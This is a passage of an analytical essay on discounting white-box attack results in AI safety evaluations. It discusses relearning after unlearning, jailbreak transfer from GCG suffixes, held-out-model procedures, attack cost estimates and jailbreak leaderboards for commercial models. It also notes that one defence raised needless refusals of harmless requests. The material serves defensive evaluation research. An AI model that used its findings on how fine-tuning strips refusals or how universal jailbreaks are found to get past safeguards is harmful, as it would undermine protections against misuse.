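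A model can also contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step of gradient descent. Suppose a model with parameters a and b outputs abx for an input x, and the correct answer is x. With (a, b) set to (0, 1) or (0, 0), the model always outputs zero, so it contains no information about the task. One step can take (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is always right, but (0, 0) never improves because its gradient is zero. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

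They tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models by rescaling some of the weights without changing any output, then fine-tuning each model on 1,173 biology questions for 293 steps. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on 100 held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
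|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The unfiltered model could also be made to look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues call the original results "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

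The table supports a weaker conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions measures how quickly a model memorizes answers that the attack supplies, which is the problem Feng and colleagues describe. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the gap between the two models from 14.7 points to 6.0. The remaining gap, six questions in 100, could be due to chance or to the knowledge that filtering kept out. The experiment also compares a filtered model rescaled to learn quickly with an unfiltered model that has its original weights. An attacker would use the fastest version of each, but the experiment did not rescale an unfiltered model to learn quickly.

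O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 paper predates the objection, but its attack ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 293 in the shorter test, and used scientific text instead of exam questions. The shorter test shows that the number of fine-tuning steps needed to undo a defence can change greatly while the model's behaviour stays the same, which is a problem for any defence measured by that number. It doesn't show that rescaling would also defeat the filtered models in the longer attack. In a separate test on a very small language model, Rosati and colleagues used rescaling to cut the number of steps needed to undo unlearning from 280 to 25, though they made that comparison only once.

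### Suppression during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents with false information about biology, but found no convincing benefit. Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a different addition in *DETER* (November 2026). They filtered medical text out of pretraining and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. For comparison, they trained models with filtering alone, with a finer filter that hides individual medical words, and with filtering followed by RMU.

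The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. The second column gives the rise in error on medical questions before any attack, so higher numbers mean stronger suppression. The third gives how much medical text is needed to bring the model's error on medical papers down to an unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Rise in error on medical questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
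|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual words | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU had the strongest effect before the attack, but undoing it took about a fourteenth as much text as undoing suppression during pretraining. In models half that size, RMU also had a stronger initial effect than suppression during pretraining but was easier to undo. In the two smallest models, suppression during pretraining had the stronger initial effect and was harder to undo. Filtering alone had the weakest effect before the attack at every size and was also the easiest to undo, so the four methods together show no inverse relationship between initial strength and resistance to being undone. That resistance seems to depend more on the timing of the intervention than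 on its initial strength.

Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule for each model, which guards against an overall difference in how fast the models train, but not against the kind of rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used, which speeds up some weights and slows down others. The protection is also small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

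## How an evaluation should discount a white-box peak

The discount for a white-box peak depends mainly on whether the score measures an attack or a defence, and on who will have the model's weights. No single percentage can convert the peak into an expected result in use, because the same safeguard can hold up in one new setting and fail in another.

### Who holds the weights

Suppose a researcher tunes jailbreaks on an open-weight model and they succeed on 90% of harmful requests. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the search, so the developer should not discount the 90%. It may be too low, since real attackers can also fine-tune the model. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that minimal fine-tuning often removes refusals. The developer also can't count on old attacks to stop working. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports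 that an older jailbreak worked unmodified on the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

An attack tuned on another model matters for a closed target only as far as it transfers, so evaluators have to measure the transfer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tuned GCG suffixes on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and tried them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. (Their methods section names a different source model.) The attack succeeded on 99% of requests on the source and 15% on the target. Without a discount, a developer would have overestimated the danger more than sixfold, but the attack still succeeded on about 30 of the 200 requests, too many to dismiss. Success on the target levelled off early, but each search ran for at most ten steps, so we can't tell from these results how a full-length search would perform.

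A developer can also run white-box attacks on its own closed model. Any input that succeeds reveals a real weakness, but outsiders would have to find that input without gradients, and it is unclear how much effort that would take.

A defence's score needs a discount whoever holds the weights, because it is only an upper bound on robustness.

| Score | Attackers hold the weights | Attackers have only an interface |
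|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the deployed model | No discount | Keep the weakness on record and estimate the cost of finding it from outside |
| Attack success on another model | Attack the deployed model directly instead | Discount by measured transfer |
| Defence score | Discount for new prompts and for changes to the weights | Discount for new prompts |

### A procedure with held-out models

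Before tuning anything, the evaluator should describe the intended setting: which models, what access the attacker has, how many tries, and who judges the replies. Otherwise a method may win only because it had more resources. When Suya and colleagues let an older attack on image classifiers use surrogate models, the result overturned a published claim that a newer attack was better.

The next step is to divide the models and attacks into those used for tuning and those held out. It's best to hold out whole families. A fine-tuned copy of the source model shares most of its quirks, so success on it is weak evidence of success on an unrelated model. Similarly, a second version of GCG is a poor test of a defence trained on the first.

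For attacks, the evaluator should publish a table with a row for every source model and a column for every target. The diagonal holds the white-box scores, and the other cells show transfer. An average over the whole table would hide whether an attack works moderately everywhere or only on weakly defended targets. The table should also give each target's failure rate without any attack.

The evaluator should save each method at several tuning strengths and plot the held-out results against strength. If the held-out results keep rising, more tuning helps. If they fall while the source score rises, the method is overfitting.

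An evaluation should choose the strength using one set of models, the validation models, and report final results on models that were not used to make the choice. Picking the best of several strengths inflates the validation score through the winner's curse, just as tuning inflates the source score.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has four models and three training recipes, A, B and C, for making a model resist jailbreaks. The developer tunes each recipe on model 1, uses model 2 to choose how strongly to apply it, and keeps models 3 and 4 for the final test. Each score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not comply with, and every test uses the same attacks. A real evaluation would repeat the final test with new attacks. Each cell below gives the score on model 1, then the score on model 2.

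| Recipe | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74, 57 | 90, 66 | 97, 58 |
| B | 70, 58 | 81, 65 | 86, 69 |
| C | 65, 55 | 73, 60 | 78, 63 |

Recipe A has the highest white-box peak, 97, but heavy training lowers its score on model 2. The developer therefore uses medium training for A and heavy training for B and C, then tests models 3 and 4.

| Recipe | Model 1 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Flat 30% discount | Shrinkage estimate | Worst held-out result |
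|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 34 | 63 | 53.5 | 34 |
| B | 86 | 76 | 48 | 60 | 58.5 | 48 |
| C | 78 | 60 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 54 |

Each way of discounting favours a different recipe. The flat discount takes 30% off every recipe's score on model 1. This cannot change the ranking, so A stays ahead despite its poor result on model 4.

The shrinkage estimate starts from the average over models 3 and 4, which is 52 for A, 62 for B and 57 for C. It then moves each average towards the typical result for such recipes, which we can suppose earlier projects put at 55. The fraction k of the distance that remains comes from the shrinkage formula, with variation between models as the noise:

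$$k = \frac{180}{180 + 360/n}$$

Here 180 is the variance in true quality between recipes, 360 is the variance in one recipe's results between models, and n is the number of untouched models. With two untouched models, k is 0.5, so B's 62 becomes 58.5.

B overtakes A because the estimate uses held-out results. Shrinking the scores on model 1 by the same k would have left A in front. Shrinkage can also change the order of held-out averages when recipes have been tested on different numbers of models. A recipe that scored 70 on one held-out model would have a k of 1/3 and an estimate of 60, while one that averaged 62 over twelve models would have a k of 0.86 and an estimate of 61.

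Judging recipes by their worst held-out result favours C, which has mediocre results but no very bad ones. This rule is sensible when attackers can choose among several models protected by the same recipe. A developer who plans to use a recipe on one more model of a similar kind would do better with the shrinkage estimate, which favours B. The worst result also depends heavily on which models are tested. Without model 4, the rule would favour B. Adding models can lower a recipe's worst result but never raise it, so the rule is fair only if every recipe is tested on the same models.

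The example also shows why an evaluation should report the uncertainty across models. If the developer used 200 requests per model, the variation between requests would give B's average of 62 a standard error of about 2.3 points, but the variation between models 3 and 4 gives it a standard error of 14 points. A conventional 95% interval based on two models would cover every score from 0 to 100. Thousands more requests would hardly narrow it, so the money would be better spent on testing more models.

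### Stronger white-box tests as predictors

Evaluators usually correct an inflated defence score by testing the defence in a new setting, but a harsher white-box test can also help. Che and colleagues propose attacking a language model's activations and weights even if real attackers will only be able to send prompts, much as engineers test buildings under loads greater than they expect in use.

They tested the idea on 65 versions of one Llama 3 model, covering eight unlearning methods at different stages of training. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge of hazardous biology as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private attack that the rest of the team could not see. On 60 of the 65 versions, fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack. A developer of a closed model could therefore use the result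 of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might recover.

A white-box estimate can be far too cautious. For the best version of each unlearning method, the strongest attack on activations or weights left the exam score 7 to 40 points higher than the strongest prompt attack did. The white-box score was also a poor guide to which method resists prompts best, since the rank correlation between the two scores across the eight methods is about −0.15, calculated from the researchers' figures.

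Milder changes predicted the success of prompt attacks better. The damage from deleting some of the weights, fine-tuning on harmless text or disturbing the activations did correlate with that success. Adding such tests to a statistical model based on other prompt attacks raised the correlation between its predictions and the success of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83. But all these versions came from one base model, and a smaller comparison of nine models trained to refuse jailbreaks showed no reliable correlation.

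Research on privacy also suggests that stronger white-box tests give results that generalize better. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that use a face classifier's gradients to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Researchers usually test privacy defences against one such attack with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues changed its objective and made its steps ten times larger. On one face dataset, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except one deliberately built to sacrifice robustness.

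NegLS, the defence that had looked best, lost the most, with its leakage rising from 10.5% to 69.2%. It fell from first to fifth among eight practical defences. The rest of the ranking changed less, and the rank correlation between the old and new results, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.62. A high score on the standard test was therefore still a moderately good sign, although the highest score was misleading. On a second collection of faces, however, NegLS leaked only slightly more than before.

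The researchers then tried to predict leakage from a model's accuracy with and without adversarial changes to its inputs. Earlier work had found that more robust models leak more, but only for a few defences, and had suggested that newer ones would be exceptions. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship on the original group of three defences and an undefended model, then tested it on other defences and training methods. The fit on these held-out cases was 0.598 with the standard attack and 0.655 with the adaptive ones, where 1 is a perfect fit. Combining the adaptive attacks with a more robust classifier to evaluate the reconstructions raised it to 0.740. Changing only the classifier gave 0.701, a larger improvement than changing only the attack.

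### Predicting vulnerability from similar models

An evaluator who can't test every target may be able to estimate the discount from tests on similar models. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on one model is a more reliable guide to its success on another when the two have similar activations. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found a comparable pattern in image classifiers. For some kinds of attack, their statistical model predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Overall similarity between the networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the study couldn't test the effect of very high or very low similarity.

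Both of these methods need the target's activations. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used only the models' replies. They sent the same prompts to 82 models, converted each reply into a vector and treated models as close if their replies had similar vectors. To predict how often jailbreaks would work on a new model, they averaged the known jailbreak success rates of the models closest to it. They repeatedly fitted the method on 50 models and tested it on 29 others. An evaluation needs this kind of split across models to estimate a discount.

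Neighbours were most useful when the researchers had sent only a few prompts to the new model. One estimate combined the neighbours' rates with the new model's own result. On average, the neighbours' rates got 83% of the weight after one prompt and 16% after 50. Harmless prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones for finding neighbours, so a developer could make a rough estimate without asking for anything dangerous.

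Helm and colleagues also measured how well a defence transfers between models. The defence placed an example of a harmful request and a refusal before the user's prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried it on others. The further apart two models were, the less the borrowed example reduced jailbreaks. The correlation was −0.88, but it comes from averages over ten groups of model pairs, which hide most of the variation. An evaluator could use a relationship like this to set a larger discount for more distant models.

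The gain from choosing the nearest model was modest. A defence borrowed from it cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one borrowed from the same company's models. The reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points when a language model was used to score the replies instead of a list of refusal phrases. The defence also reduced the share of harmless requests that models answered from 73% to 41%, and on new attacks, needless refusals rose about as much as harmful replies fell. An evaluation should therefore report a discounted safety score alongside a measure of usefulness on the same held-out models.

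### Measuring what an attack costs

A success rate doesn't measure how much work an attacker had to do. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured that work in arithmetic operations, including those needed to run the target, compute gradients and judge replies. They recorded the average number of operations an attack had used by the time it succeeded on half of the requests.

By this measure, larger models gained much more protection against some attacks than others. From the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion), the effort needed for GCG rose 20-fold, while the effort needed for fixed jailbreak templates rose only 2.8-fold. The discount that suits a white-box attack can therefore be much too large for a simpler attack.

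The study also compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received further safety training. The table shows success rates after ten steps.

| Attack | Original model | With further safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% |

The extra training helped against PAIR, which generates readable prompts, but made the model much easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used natural-language attacks. An evaluator who held out only PAIR would have concluded that the training clearly helped.

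FAR.AI estimates costs in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke published jailbreak techniques into 67 building blocks and combined them into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an expert. In July 2026 they tested these on four commercial models through the models' ordinary interfaces. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

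Each jailbreak was first tested on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on all 72. The new requests guard against jailbreaks that passed by luck, but the final 72 appear to include the 32 from the earlier rounds, so the last check isn't fully independent.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost per jailbreak found, random search |
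|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues also estimated what a single attacker would spend before finding one reliable jailbreak. The estimate is roughly the price of an attempt, times the attempts needed per candidate, times the number of candidates tried. It discounts jailbreaks that work on only some requests. A jailbreak that worked on half of the requests or fewer counts as 0, and one that worked on 90% counts as 1. Between those points, the value rises in a straight line from 0.3 to 1, so a jailbreak that worked on 70% counts as 0.65. The estimate also rises if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another. Changing the shape of the discount hardly affected the results, and the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting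 they tried.

The dollar amounts depend much more on the definition. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, calculated as total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it works. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

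For the two models that held up, the report gives a lower limit of $14,200, based on the statistical rule that if none of n random candidates works, the true share that would work is probably below 3/n. The limit applies only to combinations of these building blocks. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that revises its attack based on the target's responses, and say that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that a universal jailbreak had drawn help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed that the perfect score had needed a discount.

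### What developers and public evaluations report

According to FAR.AI's announcement, developers mostly describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. This shows whether the model has improved, but not whether it is secure by a common standard or how it compares with competitors' models. To discount a developer's score, a reader would also need to know which of the attacks the developer used while building the safeguard.

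A new version can also improve in one area and not in others. Ten expert-built jailbreaks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. A discount measured on one version shouldn't be applied to the next without a new test.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, also from FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Comparing the two would show how much the safeguards contribute, and therefore how much protection would be lost if they failed. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, similarly reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. The attacks are publicly known, so a developer may have trained on them, and a small gap may be weak evidence that the system can resist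 new ones.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and invites outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks that work on Claude Fable 5. These reports keep supplying attacks that the developer did not choose, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

None of these measures is a common standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Some outside testers also get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July. With so little time, I would cut some prompts before cutting the held-out attacks, since extra prompts do little to reduce the largest uncertainties.

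### Does discounting attacks breed complacency?

A developer could misuse this discount to dismiss every alarming white-box result as unlikely to transfer. But an attack's failure to transfer in a test is weak evidence of safety. If an attack fails on all five held-out models, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar models it would break is still 45%, even if the five are a random sample. The attacker may also have a better source model than the evaluator did, or may make one by training a model on the target's harmless replies.

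The developer can record the weakness separately from the estimate of how far it transfers. The discount then affects only the estimated risk to other systems, and the developer still has to fix the model on which the attack worked. For a dangerous capability, the estimate should use the upper end of the plausible range for transfer instead of the average.

Refusing to discount attacks is also a problem, because if every white-box success counts as an equal threat to every model, a developer can't tell which to fix first. The developer may spend months on strings that work on one small open model while a readable prompt works on the product itself. For example, in Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GCG succeeded on 73% of requests and fixed templates on 94%, and the templates reached the halfway mark with about a seventeenth of the computation.
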